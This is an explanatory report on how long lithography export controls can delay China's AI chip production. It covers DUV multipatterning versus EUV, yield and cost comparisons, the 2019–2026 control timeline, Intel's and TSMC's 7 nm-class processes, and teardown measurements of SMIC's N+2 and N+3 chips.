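# How long lithography export controls can delay a determined state's AI compute

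## How chips are printed and what the export controls withhold

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The machine that does this, called a scanner, limits how small the parts of a chip can be, and so how much computing a given piece of silicon can do. The most precise scanners use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells them. China has never received one. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, let ASML's licence to ship one there lapse. Since 2022 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have added controls on older scanners, other chipmaking equipment and the memory that most AI chips need.

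China still makes AI chips. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), its largest contract chipmaker, prints them for Huawei, the telecoms company that also designs China's leading AI processors. SMIC uses the generation of scanner before EUV, which focuses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. DUV light prints less finely than EUV, so SMIC prints a single layer in several steps. The extra steps add expense and take machine time, and each can spoil the chip. The size of these losses determines how long the controls can delay a state determined to have its own AI computing power, or compute.

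### From light to a finished layer

A factory builds a chip one layer at a time. It deposits a thin film on the wafer, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and loads the wafer into the scanner. The scanner shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer. The scanner's optics shrink the image and focus it on one small field of the wafer. The wafer then shifts, and the scanner exposes the next field. Baking and developing fix the pattern in the resist. Reactive gases etch away the film wherever the resist leaves it bare, and on some layers a beam of ions changes the electrical properties of the silicon underneath. The factory strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, says the whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

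How fine a pattern one exposure can print follows from a formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML uses to explain its machines:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Pitch is the width of one line plus one gap in a row of lines, and half-pitch is half of that. Numerical aperture measures how much light the optics collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the resist, the angle of the light and corrections to the mask, and its physical minimum is 0.25.

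Immersion DUV, which projects light through water, uses a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35. Dividing gives 143 nm, and multiplying by the minimum k1 of 0.25 gives a half-pitch of about 36 nm, or lines every 71 nm. ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i resolve 38 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*. That means lines every 76 nm and a k1 of about 0.27, which leaves almost no room for improvement at this wavelength and aperture.

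EUV has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and, in the standard machines, a numerical aperture of 0.33. The same formula gives a minimum half-pitch of about 10 nm, or lines every 20 nm. At an easier k1 of 0.4, the lines are 33 nm apart. The wavelength is 14 times shorter than in immersion DUV, but the aperture is only a quarter as large, so EUV can print lines about three and a half times closer together at the same k1.

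EUV light is hard to produce. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, a weak laser pulse flattens a falling droplet of tin into a pancake, then a stronger pulse turns the pancake into plasma that gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second.

The formula also somewhat overstates how fine a pattern EUV can print in practice. According to an article on the industry site SemiWiki, an EUV system spreads a single point of the image over about 25 nm, and random defects become a problem below a half-pitch of 17 nm, well above the optical limit. Factories with EUV therefore also print their finest layers in more than one exposure. EUV postpones the need for multiple exposures by a few chip generations, the same ones in which China is trying to compete.

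### Printing one layer several times

Multipatterning prints features finer than a single exposure allows. For example, a layer may need lines every 40 nm when the scanner can print them only every 80 nm in one exposure.

The simplest method is to print and etch twice, which engineers call litho-etch-litho-etch. The scanner prints every other line, 80 nm apart, and the factory etches them. The factory then coats the wafer again, and the scanner prints the missing lines in the gaps with a second mask. A third and fourth round can add more lines between these.

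Printing a layer in more than one exposure depends on overlay, the accuracy with which one printed pattern lines up with the one before it. If the lines and gaps should each be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 4 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 24 nm and 16 nm across the chip. Circuits designed for even spacing then get stray electrical effects or a short.

More exposures make misalignment worse. If each exposure is misaligned with the previous one by a random 2 nm, the fourth pattern typically sits about 3.5 nm from the first (2 nm times the square root of three, since the errors partly cancel). Aligning every exposure to a common mark stops the errors from accumulating, but going from two patterns to four still means that six pairs must line up instead of one. The room for error also shrinks, because when lines repeat every 20 nm, the gap between them is only 10 nm. The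 final result depends on misalignment between patterns combined with deviations in each line's width, which ASML calls edge placement error.

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids the second exposure. The scanner prints a temporary core every 80 nm, and the factory trims each core to 20 nm wide. The factory then coats everything with a 20 nm film and etches straight down, which clears the film from flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of each core. Removing the cores leaves two sidewalls for each one, so there is a line every 40 nm. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the process, using those lines as the second set of cores. The factory thins them to 10 nm, coats them with 10 nm of film, etches the film, and removes the cores, which leaves a line every 20 nm from one pass through the scanner.

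Because the sidewalls grow on the cores, the two halves of the pattern cannot be misaligned with each other, as two separate exposures can. But errors in core width still make the spacing uneven. If cores meant to be 20 nm wide come out at 22 nm, the gaps alternate between 22 nm and 18 nm, and in SAQP that unevenness carries into the second round. The factory therefore has to control film thickness and etching to within about a nanometre across the whole wafer.

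Self-aligned methods also produce only long, unbroken parallel lines, whereas a circuit needs lines that stop and start. The factory has to cut them using more masks and exposures. According to SemiWiki, immersion DUV can print only lines at 40 nm spacing, so every break needs a separate cut exposure. Each cut must sever one line without damaging its neighbour. Making alternate lines from different materials helps, because an etch can then remove one material and leave the other, but it requires a second set of cut masks. Cutting therefore reintroduces the overlay problem. Chinese researchers have considered using six masks on a single layer for 5 nm-class chips.

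Every exposure needs its own mask, coating, baking, developing, etching and measurement, as well as scanner time. A scanner that exposes 200 wafers an hour can finish 200 wafers an hour if the layer needs one exposure, but only 50 if it needs four. A factory that can buy more scanners can pay to make up the lost output, but one that cannot prints fewer wafers.

Sources disagree about how large the expense is. ASML argues that replacing several DUV steps with one EUV exposure reduces the number of masks and process steps and improves yield. The SemiWiki article reaches nearly the opposite conclusion on cost. According to the article, two DUV exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure, four DUV exposures are cheaper than two EUV exposures, and four DUV exposures use just under 85% of the energy of one EUV exposure.

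ASML sells the expensive EUV machines, so its view needs some discounting. The SemiWiki figures, though, are one author's estimate and depend on which patterning recipes the author chose to compare. They cover only patterning and leave out the chips that misalignment ruins. If the estimate is roughly right, what China loses without EUV is mostly yield and scanner hours rather than money spent per layer.

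### From wafers to working chips

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process, or node, with a length, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm, but no feature on the chip has to be that size. Line spacing and transistor density (the number of transistors per square millimetre) are more informative, which is why analysts cut open SMIC's phone chips to measure the spacing.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's newest AI chips on a 3 nm-class process, which the research group Epoch AI puts at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. It puts N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, at 113 million. Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7 nm node in one place and 5–7 nm-class in others, which suggests that such labels are loose. The density figures are firmer, and they mean that Nvidia can fit about twice as many arithmetic units into the same area.

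A wafer is a disc of silicon 300 mm across, which the factory cuts into rectangular dies. Some of the dies do not work. The simplest model of yield, the share that do, assumes that chip-killing flaws fall on the wafer at random and that one flaw is enough to kill a die:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Area is in square centimetres, and defect density is the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. At a defect density of 0.2, a 1 cm² die, about the size of a phone processor, yields exp(−0.2), or 82%. An 8 cm² die, close to the largest anyone makes, yields exp(−1.6), or 20%.

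Excluding partial dies at the edge, a wafer holds about 640 of the small dies or 65 of the large ones, of which about 520 small dies or 13 large ones work. The small dies therefore provide about five times as much working silicon by area, from the same wafer on the same machines. If the defect density doubles to 0.4, yield falls to 67% for the small die and 4% for the large one, which leaves fewer than three good large dies per wafer.

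A process that is good enough for phone chips can be a poor one for AI chips because AI chips are larger. Each extra patterning step adds a few more flaws per unit area, and yield falls exponentially with that flaw density times the chip's area, so extra steps hurt AI chips most.

The formula can underestimate the yield of large dies for two reasons. Real flaws tend to cluster, so more large dies escape damage than the formula predicts, and designers include spare processing cores so that they can switch off a damaged one and still sell the chip. Misalignment can push yield below the prediction, because one badly aligned exposure can ruin every die it covers. The formula is more reliable for comparing large and small dies on the same process than for predicting a particular factory's yield.

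Chipmakers measure capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of fresh wafers a factory puts into production each month. Multiplying this by the number of good dies per wafer gives monthly output. In the example above, 10,000 wafer starts a month would make about 130,000 good large dies, or 26,000 at the higher defect density. Any estimate of China's AI chip production depends on these factors, and an error in one changes the total by the same proportion.

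### What goes into an AI chip

"Chip" can mean either a single die or the finished package, and the difference matters for AI processors. The package holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits beside them. An interposer underneath, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, links the logic to the memory through thousands of tiny connections.

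A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so designers who want more compute put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package.

This layout creates several possible bottlenecks for a state under export controls. Good logic dies without HBM cannot become finished AI chips of the usual kind, and a failed assembly wastes the good dies in it. Overall yield is therefore wafer yield multiplied by packaging yield. If 60% of dies work and 80% of packages survive assembly, only 48% of the dies that went into production end up in a product.

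AI chips differ widely, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100 that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI takes a chip's peak speed on eight-bit numbers, a format common in AI work, and divides it by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at about 1,000 trillion, counts as about half an H100. An older Huawei chip, the 910C, has no native support for eight-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on sixteen-bit numbers, where the H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second.

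H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical performance and leave out memory, the links between chips, and software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower than its count suggests, because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. The unit is useful for adding up a country's compute, but it probably favours China.

### The controls, 2019 to 2026

The first control was the Dutch government's refusal, after American lobbying, to renew an export licence. In 2018 it had licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes how American officials looked for a way to stop the sale. American law then let Washington require a licence for a foreign product if American parts made up more than 25% of its value.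 The Commerce Department audited the machine, and by one source's account it fell short of the threshold, so Washington had to persuade the Dutch. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the prime minister, Mark Rutte, and in July 2019 the White House gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology.

Washington has since widened its legal reach through "foreign direct product" rules, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. But the Dutch and Japanese governments still license exports of their own companies' scanners, and neither names China as the target. The Dutch call their measure "country-neutral", and Japan's rules apply whatever the destination, according to *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a translation by the think tank CSIS.

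The main dates are these:

- 30 June 2019: ASML's Dutch licence to ship an EUV scanner to China expires unused.
- 7 October 2022: the United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. It also requires Americans to get a licence before they support advanced chip production there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets a presumption of denial for most chip licences.
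- 23 July 2023: Japan's licence requirement takes effect for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, four of them for lithography by the count in Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023). The list covers all immersion scanners, according to press reports in Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China*.
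- 1 September 2023: a Dutch licence requirement begins for certain advanced chipmaking equipment. The government had announced the order to parliament in March and published it on 30 June, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). For ASML it covers the NXT:2000i and later immersion models.
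- 25 October 2023: the United States publishes two more rules, which add equipment to its list and tighten the limits on AI chips.
- 7 September 2024: the Dutch requirement widens to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. ASML (2024) called this a technical change, since those machines had needed an American licence before and would now need a Dutch one.
- 2 December 2024: the United States brings HBM under control, with compliance due by 31 December, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The law firm summary Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) also counts 24 newly controlled types of equipment and 140 additions to the Entity List, the American trade blacklist.
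- November 2025: the European Union adds immersion scanners to its own control list, which extends the licence requirement to all member states.

As of late 2026, these rules keep EUV out of China entirely but deliberately leave a gap for immersion scanners. Exporting these requires a licence, but the Dutch judge each application separately, and the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) states that "this is not an export ban". As of June 2026, China could still import the NXT:1980Di, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, though the rules limit which factories may receive it.

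That is the same family of machine that can print 7 nm-class chips with multipatterning. An American bill, the MATCH Act, would close the gap. As of late November it had not become law and the Dutch government was working to stop it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The controls on finished chips are also looser than they look on paper, since Nvidia still sells some advanced AI chips to China (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

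A state under these rules can make AI chips, but at higher cost, lower yield and lower volume. Cost rises because the process needs more masks, steps and machines. Yield falls because more steps leave more flaws, and a large AI die is more likely than a small one to contain a flaw. Volume falls because each wafer takes more scanner hours, and foreign governments license scanners one sale at a time. A rich government can cover the cost and its engineers can raise the yield with practice, but neither money nor practice will get it many more scanners until its own industry can build them. Together, these penalties leave the state's compute years behind what it would have had with EUV.

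## Intel and TSMC: 7 nm-class chips made without EUV by firms that could buy any tool

China lacks EUV, but it also lacks unrestricted access to the best immersion scanners and to much of the other foreign equipment a chip factory uses. The effect of lacking EUV alone is easiest to see in firms that could buy everything else. Until about 2019 every chipmaker was in that position, because ASML's EUV machines were not yet ready for volume production. TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm-class chips with immersion DUV in those years, though with longer production times and probably lower yields, as Dick James notes in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. TSMC had a commercial success within months, while Intel was three years late.

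### TSMC's N7

TSMC began volume production of its 7 nm process, N7, in April 2018. It had 18 customer designs by then and expected more than 50 by the end of the year (Shilov 2018, *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips*). Apple used N7 for its A12 phone processor, and Huawei, which could still buy from TSMC, used it for the Kirin 980. By the first quarter of 2019, N7 brought in 22% of TSMC's revenue. In *Excellent power, performance and area benefit, proven process maturity*, TSMC claims that N7 set company records for how fast its defect density fell and its output grew.

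TSMC made 7 nm chips without EUV partly by keeping most line spacings within reach of double patterning. One immersion exposure can print lines about 76 nm apart, so self-aligned double patterning (SADP) can reach about 38 nm. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* lists the spacing TSMC chose for each layer. The five lowest metal layers have the finest wires, which are 40 nm apart, just within reach of SADP. The wires in the next five layers are 76 nm apart, so each layer needs only one exposure. Only the fins, the thin silicon ridges that form the transistors, need quadruple patterning (SAQP), because they are 30 nm apart.

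Fins are easy to make with SAQP because they are long parallel lines. Intel also used it for fins, starting with cores 136 nm apart and ending with fins every 34 nm. According to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018*, this took three more etches and one more deposition than SADP, but no extra exposure. Wires are harder because they need many cuts.

TSMC had also already done much of the work for N7 on its short-lived 10 nm process, which it treated as practice. That process reduced the metal spacing from 64 nm to 42 nm, and N7 reduced it by only another 2 nm.

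### Intel's 10 nm

Intel's 10 nm process was comparable to TSMC's 7 nm. TechInsights' teardown, *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018), found that Intel had shrunk its tightest metal spacing from 52 nm to 36 nm in a single generation, about 2 nm tighter than double patterning can print. Intel therefore used self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) on its two lowest metal layers, at 40 nm and 36 nm. When Intel presented the process, Semiconductor Digest (2017) called this "really ambitious" and noted that the company was accepting more complexity and cost for density.

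The schedule had begun to slip well before then. The first official delay, in 2015, moved Intel's 10 nm processors to 2017 (Burt, 2015, *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017*). Later delays moved mass production to 2019 (Shilov, 2018, *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*), and the last moved 10 nm to late 2019 (bit-tech, 2018, *Intel pushes 10nm back to late 2019*).

| When Intel gave the date | Expected arrival of 10 nm in volume |
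|---|---|
| Original plan | Second half of 2016 |
| July 2015 | Second half of 2017 |
| By late 2017 | 2018 |
| April 2018 | 2019, half not specified |
| July 2018 | Late 2019, in shops |

Intel shipped a few 10 nm chips in early 2018 but would not say who was buying them. The first real product line, the Ice Lake laptop processors, launched in 2019. *Intel CFO: Our 10nm Will Be Less Profitable than 22nm* (Cutress, 2020) transcribes a talk in which the finance chief, George Davis, told investors that 10 nm would be less productive than both 14 nm and 22 nm, the two generations before it. At that time, server chips, which tend to be larger, were not due until the end of 2020. Intel later clarified that some of Davis's remarks about performance referred to profit margins.

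Intel gave much the same explanation for the delay in 2015 and 2018. In July 2015 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, blamed harder lithography and a rising number of multipatterning steps. In April 2018 he told analysts that some features needed four, five or even six patterning steps. He attributed the poor yields to the lack of EUV, the amount of multipatterning and "the effects of that on defects", as quoted by DVHardware. On the same call he admitted that Intel "bit off a little too much" by aiming for 2.7 times the density of its 14 nm process, according to Warp2Search's *Intel outlines its struggles with 10-nm chip production*.

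The chief executive was talking to investors, and it is more comfortable to blame the physics of light than one's own engineers. Still, the two explanations are consistent, because the density target forced Intel to use SAQP on the wires. Nobody outside Intel can say how much of the trouble came from patterning alone, since Intel also switched its finest wires from copper to cobalt in the same generation, a first in high-volume manufacturing.

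Intel's gamble gave it a lead of only about 10% in transistor density over TSMC's N7. TechInsights measured about 101 million transistors per square millimetre on Intel's chip, and WikiChip Fuse gave a figure of 91 million for N7.

Two other firms faced the same choice. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, abandoned its 7 nm process in August 2018 and cited cost, according to the reference article *7 nm process*. Samsung used EUV for its 7 nm process, introduced in late 2018. Among well-funded firms with access to every other tool, the delay from going without EUV ranged from none visible to three years, and one firm gave up on the node. Much depended on how tightly each firm tried to space its wires and how well its engineers controlled defects.

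It is therefore hard to tell how much of China's lag the export controls caused. According to the dates in LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, SMIC began making 7 nm chips in 2023, five years after TSMC. Intel lost three years on a comparable process without any embargo, so the controls may not explain the whole gap. But SMIC, unlike Intel, could see which recipe had worked for TSMC.

Intel also had time to fix its 10 nm process. Krzanich said that improvements to the 14 nm process, worth 70% in performance over its lifetime, gave the company "breathing room." He refused to skip to the EUV-based 7 nm generation because the lessons from 10 nm would carry over. A state with a working older process is in a similar position, except that it has no EUV generation to skip to.

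### What TSMC gained by adding EUV

Comparing TSMC's next two 7 nm-class processes is close to a controlled experiment, because TSMC moved a few layers from DUV to EUV and kept most of the rest the same.

N7+ was TSMC's first process to use EUV, on up to four layers. It entered volume production in the second quarter of 2019, and by October its yields were similar to those of N7, which had been in production a year longer. TSMC (2019) reported that N7+ was 15% to 20% denser than N7. CDRInfo's *TSMC Talks About 7nm, 6nm and 5nm Processes, Packaging* (2019) reports that TSMC told designers at a company symposium that April to expect about 10% fewer masks than with N7.

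N6, with EUV on up to five layers, is the better comparison because it follows N7's design rules, so a customer can print the same chip on either process. In its 2019 annual report, TSMC promises better yield and a shorter production cycle than N7 for the same products, and credits both to using fewer masks. It also promises 18% more logic density, but only a redesigned chip benefits from that. TSMC's *Excellent power, Performance and Area (PPA); proven process maturity* explains that an old design moved across unchanged keeps its size and gains only in yield.

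| Process | Volume production | EUV layers | Logic density against N7 | Masks | Yield and production time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | April 2018 | None | – | About 78 (outside estimate) | – |
| N7+ | Second quarter 2019 | Up to 4 | 15–20% higher | About 10% fewer than N7 | Similar yield |
| N6 | 2020 | Up to 5 | 18% higher | Fewer than N7, number unpublished | Better yield, shorter cycle |
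| N5 | 2020 | 14 | About 84% higher | About 70 (outside estimate) | Faster yield gains than any earlier TSMC process |

TSMC published no figure for the yield gain, the time saved or the cost, and it wanted customers to migrate, so "better" could mean only a very small improvement. The mask counts for N7 and N5 are estimates by the analyst Scotten Jones on SemiWiki. They match the shape of a chart in TSMC's 5 nm paper, which gives only relative mask counts.

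Jones's figure suggests that one EUV exposure replaced roughly three DUV exposures at 7 nm. Ten percent of 78 masks is about eight, so to reduce the total by that much while adding four EUV masks, TSMC must have dropped about 12 DUV masks.

That saving is useful but modest, and TSMC did not rush to retire the older method. In July 2019 it announced N7P, an improved version of N7 that still used only DUV. However, it expected most N7 customers to move to N6 eventually, according to AnandTech's *TSMC: Most 7nm Clients Will Transition to 6nm*.

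### When DUV becomes the dearer choice

ASML had forecast a bigger saving. In 2014 its executive Martin van den Brink said that a 7 nm chip would take 34 lithography steps with immersion scanners and nine with EUV, according to a news report reposted as *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, written after 2025 sales figures were out, repeats these numbers but changes the first to "up to 34". They predate every 7 nm production process, so they are the seller's forecast rather than measurements.

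ASML updated its case for EUV at its investor day in October 2016. According to a summary of the slides in user nl's forum thread *Latest update on EUV, immersion and ASML's roadmap for 2020-2025*, a 7 nm chip needs 54 immersion exposures without EUV, or 19 immersion and nine EUV exposures with it. The nine EUV exposures therefore replace 35 immersion exposures, nearly four each. The older figure of 34 probably counted only the layers that EUV would take over. ASML also claimed that EUV would make wafers 12% cheaper, improve yield by 9% and shorten time to market by six months. If the yield gain is relative, a working chip would cost about a fifth less with EUV.

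Another member of the forum objected that ASML had assumed worst-case DUV recipes, with as many as four cut exposures on top of SAQP for one layer. N7 partly supports this objection. TSMC avoided SAQP on every metal layer by choosing 40 nm wires, and the ratio of about three to one implied by N7+ is below ASML's figure of four.

The Belgian research institute imec built a more detailed cost model, which Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV cost killer or cost savior* describes. At 150 wafers an hour, EUV was up to 30% cheaper than multipatterning on some 7 nm layers. The break-even speed varied by layer:

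- 50 to 60 wafers an hour for the first metal layer and the vertical connections beneath it
- 70 to 90 for local wiring
- about 85 for the transistor gates

EUV machines processed about 50 wafers an hour when the model came out, so the case was marginal at best. By 2020 ASML's NXE:3400C was rated at 135 an hour at a realistic light dose (Jones 2020, *SPIE 2020*), which clears every threshold. But the previous machine, which made up the installed base, had shown an average of just over 1,900 wafers a day across a week, or about 80 an hour. That is good enough for the metal layers and borderline for the gates if imec's thresholds refer to real output.

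At 7 nm, EUV was cheaper on some layers and cost about the same on others. At 5 nm, EUV's cost advantage grew. James, writing about TSMC's 5 nm paper in 2019, guessed that its finest wires were about 30 nm apart. Making them with DUV would take SAQP or three rounds of printing and etching, plus a couple of cut masks, but James expected one EUV exposure to be enough. TSMC said each EUV layer replaced more than three immersion layers, or more than four in the written version of the paper.

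Jones thinks about 15 of N5's 70 masks are EUV. Without EUV, each of those would have needed three or four DUV masks, for a total of 100 to 115, or 45% to 65% more than TSMC used. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* starts from different mask counts and also arrives at more than 110. N7+ and N6 had trimmed the count within the 7 nm generation, but James notes that 5 nm was TSMC's first new generation to need fewer masks than the one before.

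The 2023 SemiWiki estimate, which favours DUV, assumes that EUV needs two exposures per layer at 5 nm and 3 nm. It assumes that even at 7 nm, EUV prints the 40 nm wires in one exposure and cuts them in another. Which method is cheaper therefore depends on whether one EUV exposure is enough for a given layer. If it is, the imec and ASML estimates look about right, but if the layer needs two, DUV may still be cheaper on paper. TSMC's use of EUV on 14 layers at 5 nm is better evidence than either side's model, because TSMC knows its own costs. All these cost figures date from 2023 or earlier, and most from before 2020, so they are a poor guide to today's prices.

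A factory that replaces EUV with multiple DUV exposures also needs more scanners, which the cost per layer doesn't show. According to AnandTech, an EUV scanner of the time processed 175 wafers an hour and an immersion scanner 300. At four DUV exposures per layer, an immersion scanner finishes 75 layers an hour, so matching one EUV scanner takes about 2.3 of them. In 2016 an EUV scanner cost more than twice as much as an average 193 nm scanner, so total spending on scanners was roughly equal either way. Intel and TSMC could buy either kind and choose based on cost. SMIC needs the larger number of scanners and a foreign government's permission to import the best of them.

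## SMIC's phone chips, 2022 to 2026: how far older scanners have been pushed

SMIC does not publish the dimensions of its most advanced processes or the share of chips that work. Outsiders learn about these processes mostly by buying a product, cutting the chip open and measuring it. Three SMIC processes in the 7 nm class have been identified this way: N+1 in a Bitcoin miner in 2022, N+2 in a Huawei phone in 2023, and N+3 in another Huawei phone in late 2025.

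### From a Bitcoin miner to the Mate 60

According to TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, the mining chip was the most advanced SMIC product the teardown firm had seen. Mining chips are an easy first product for a new process because they repeat one small circuit many times and need little memory. TechInsights thought the chip might lead to a true 7 nm process, with smaller memory cells as well as smaller logic.

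TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* later confirmed the 7 nm label and reported many similarities to TSMC's process. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, also gave the case against the label. SMIC's fins were farther apart than those in TSMC's 10 nm process, and its gates and second metal layer had the same spacing as TSMC's. The wires in that metal layer were about 42 nm apart, a spacing that double patterning can print.

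The chip surprised the public more than the industry. Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that insiders had fully expected it, because they had long known of designs going to SMIC for this process. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* noted that SMIC had been working on 7 nm for a long time. SMIC therefore had a 7 nm-class process before October 2022, when the US introduced broad restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

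Huawei needed that process because it had lost access to TSMC in September 2020. The last flagship chip TSMC made for it, the Kirin 9000, used a 5 nm process. For the next three years Huawei's best phones ran on Qualcomm processors that export rules limited to 4G. In August 2023 it launched the Mate 60 Pro with its own new chip, the Kirin 9000S. The press guessed from its performance that the chip was at least 7 nm-class, and TechInsights confirmed that SMIC had made it on N+2.

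The finding alarmed Western governments because the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 nm, and many people believed that 7 nm required EUV. Dick James, writing for TechInsights, expected SMIC to reach 5 nm and potentially 3 nm. He thought lower yields and higher costs might not stop a government that wanted the chips for national security.

Some observers then credited SMIC with more progress than the evidence supported. In December 2023 Huawei released a laptop with the Kirin 9006C chip, which commentators took for another breakthrough. TechInsights found that TSMC had made the chip before the 2020 cut-off, according to the news site Asia Times. In early 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC would mass-produce 5 nm phone chips for Huawei that year, but Huawei's next two phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, were still made on N+2.

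SMIC's next process appeared in late 2025, in the Kirin 9030 chip in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Observers had variously expected a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (11 December 2025) identified it as N+3 and described it as a scaled-down evolution of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology.

### What the 2026 teardown measured

TechInsights shares most of its measurements only with subscribers. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) provide a fuller public set in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, the first report from a new teardown laboratory at the research firm SemiAnalysis.

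The team cut thin slices out of a Kirin 9030 and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope. Some slices ran across the fins and others across the gates, through both processor cores and memory. The team did the same with the Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6 for MediaTek. N6 suits the comparison because it is also a late 7 nm-class process, but TSMC could use EUV for it.

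| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate spacing | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Wire spacing, lowest metal layer (M0) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Wire spacing, third metal layer (M2) | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Wire spacing, fourth metal layer (M3) | 44 nm | 44 nm | 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

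Most of the N+2 column follows from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report, and its density is an estimate explained below.

The wires in SMIC's lowest metal layer are 32.5 nm apart. Double patterning with an immersion scanner reaches about 38 nm, so SMIC has to use self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning on the same layer. Intel's troubled 10 nm process also used SAQP on its lowest wires, which were a wider 36 nm apart.

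The microscope images show some of the drawbacks. The thin wires in this layer alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide, the kind of unevenness SAQP produces. The copper trenches also narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. Some taper is deliberate because it helps the copper fill the trench without gaps, but the tight spacing increases it.

SMIC also prints the fins with SAQP, which the team inferred from their spacing. In the processor cores, the distance between neighbouring pairs of fins alternated between 78 and 88 nm, which an unusual recipe with two different starting patterns could also have produced. The fins in the memory cells repeat in a different sequence. Both sequences fit a single 32 nm grid, which SMIC makes by printing lines 128 nm apart and quartering the spacing.

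These measurements come from a handful of cuts, and Ahmad and Wagner treat the smallest measurements as approximate. For a sense of the error, the third metal layer in their N6 sample measured about 43 nm instead of the usual 40, which they attribute to sparse wiring where they sampled.

### Where the density comes from, and what it leaves out

Transistor density depends mainly on the size of the standard cell, the small block of transistors that designers repeat across a chip. A cell's area is its height times its width, which is a whole number of gate spacings. The usual density measure averages the transistor densities of two common cells, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a flip-flop, which stores one bit, at 40%.

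N+3 and N6 have the same gate spacing, and N+3 is 5% denser because its cells are 5% shorter. SMIC made the cells shorter partly by placing the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, which N6 does not do. With so few samples, a 5% lead is close to a tie. Scaling N+3's density by cell area gives about 93 million transistors per square millimetre for N+2, near the 91 million of TSMC's original N7.

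The gain from N+2 to N+3 also shows up in finished circuits. Huawei's medium-sized processor cores take up 22% less space in the Kirin 9030 than in the Kirin 9020, with almost the same design. Huawei used the room for another core, a larger graphics unit and more cache, so the chip is nearly the same size, at about 140 mm². N+3 still has only about half the density of N3P, TSMC's 3 nm-class process, which has about 224 million transistors per mm².

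Transistors packed at the same density can differ in speed and power use. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of cell in the Kirin 9030, with two fins per transistor. On N6, designers can also choose a larger three-fin cell, which drives more current, for the circuits that limit a chip's speed. SMIC's customers may not have that option.

The chip's performance is well behind current phones:

- The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 Pro draws 4.5 watts. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster on integer work and draws 1 watt, so it does more than five times as much work per watt.
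- Apple's M1 core from 2020 is 57% faster than Huawei's at similar power.
- Huawei's medium and small cores could not hold their rated top speeds, which suggests limits on heat, power or stability.
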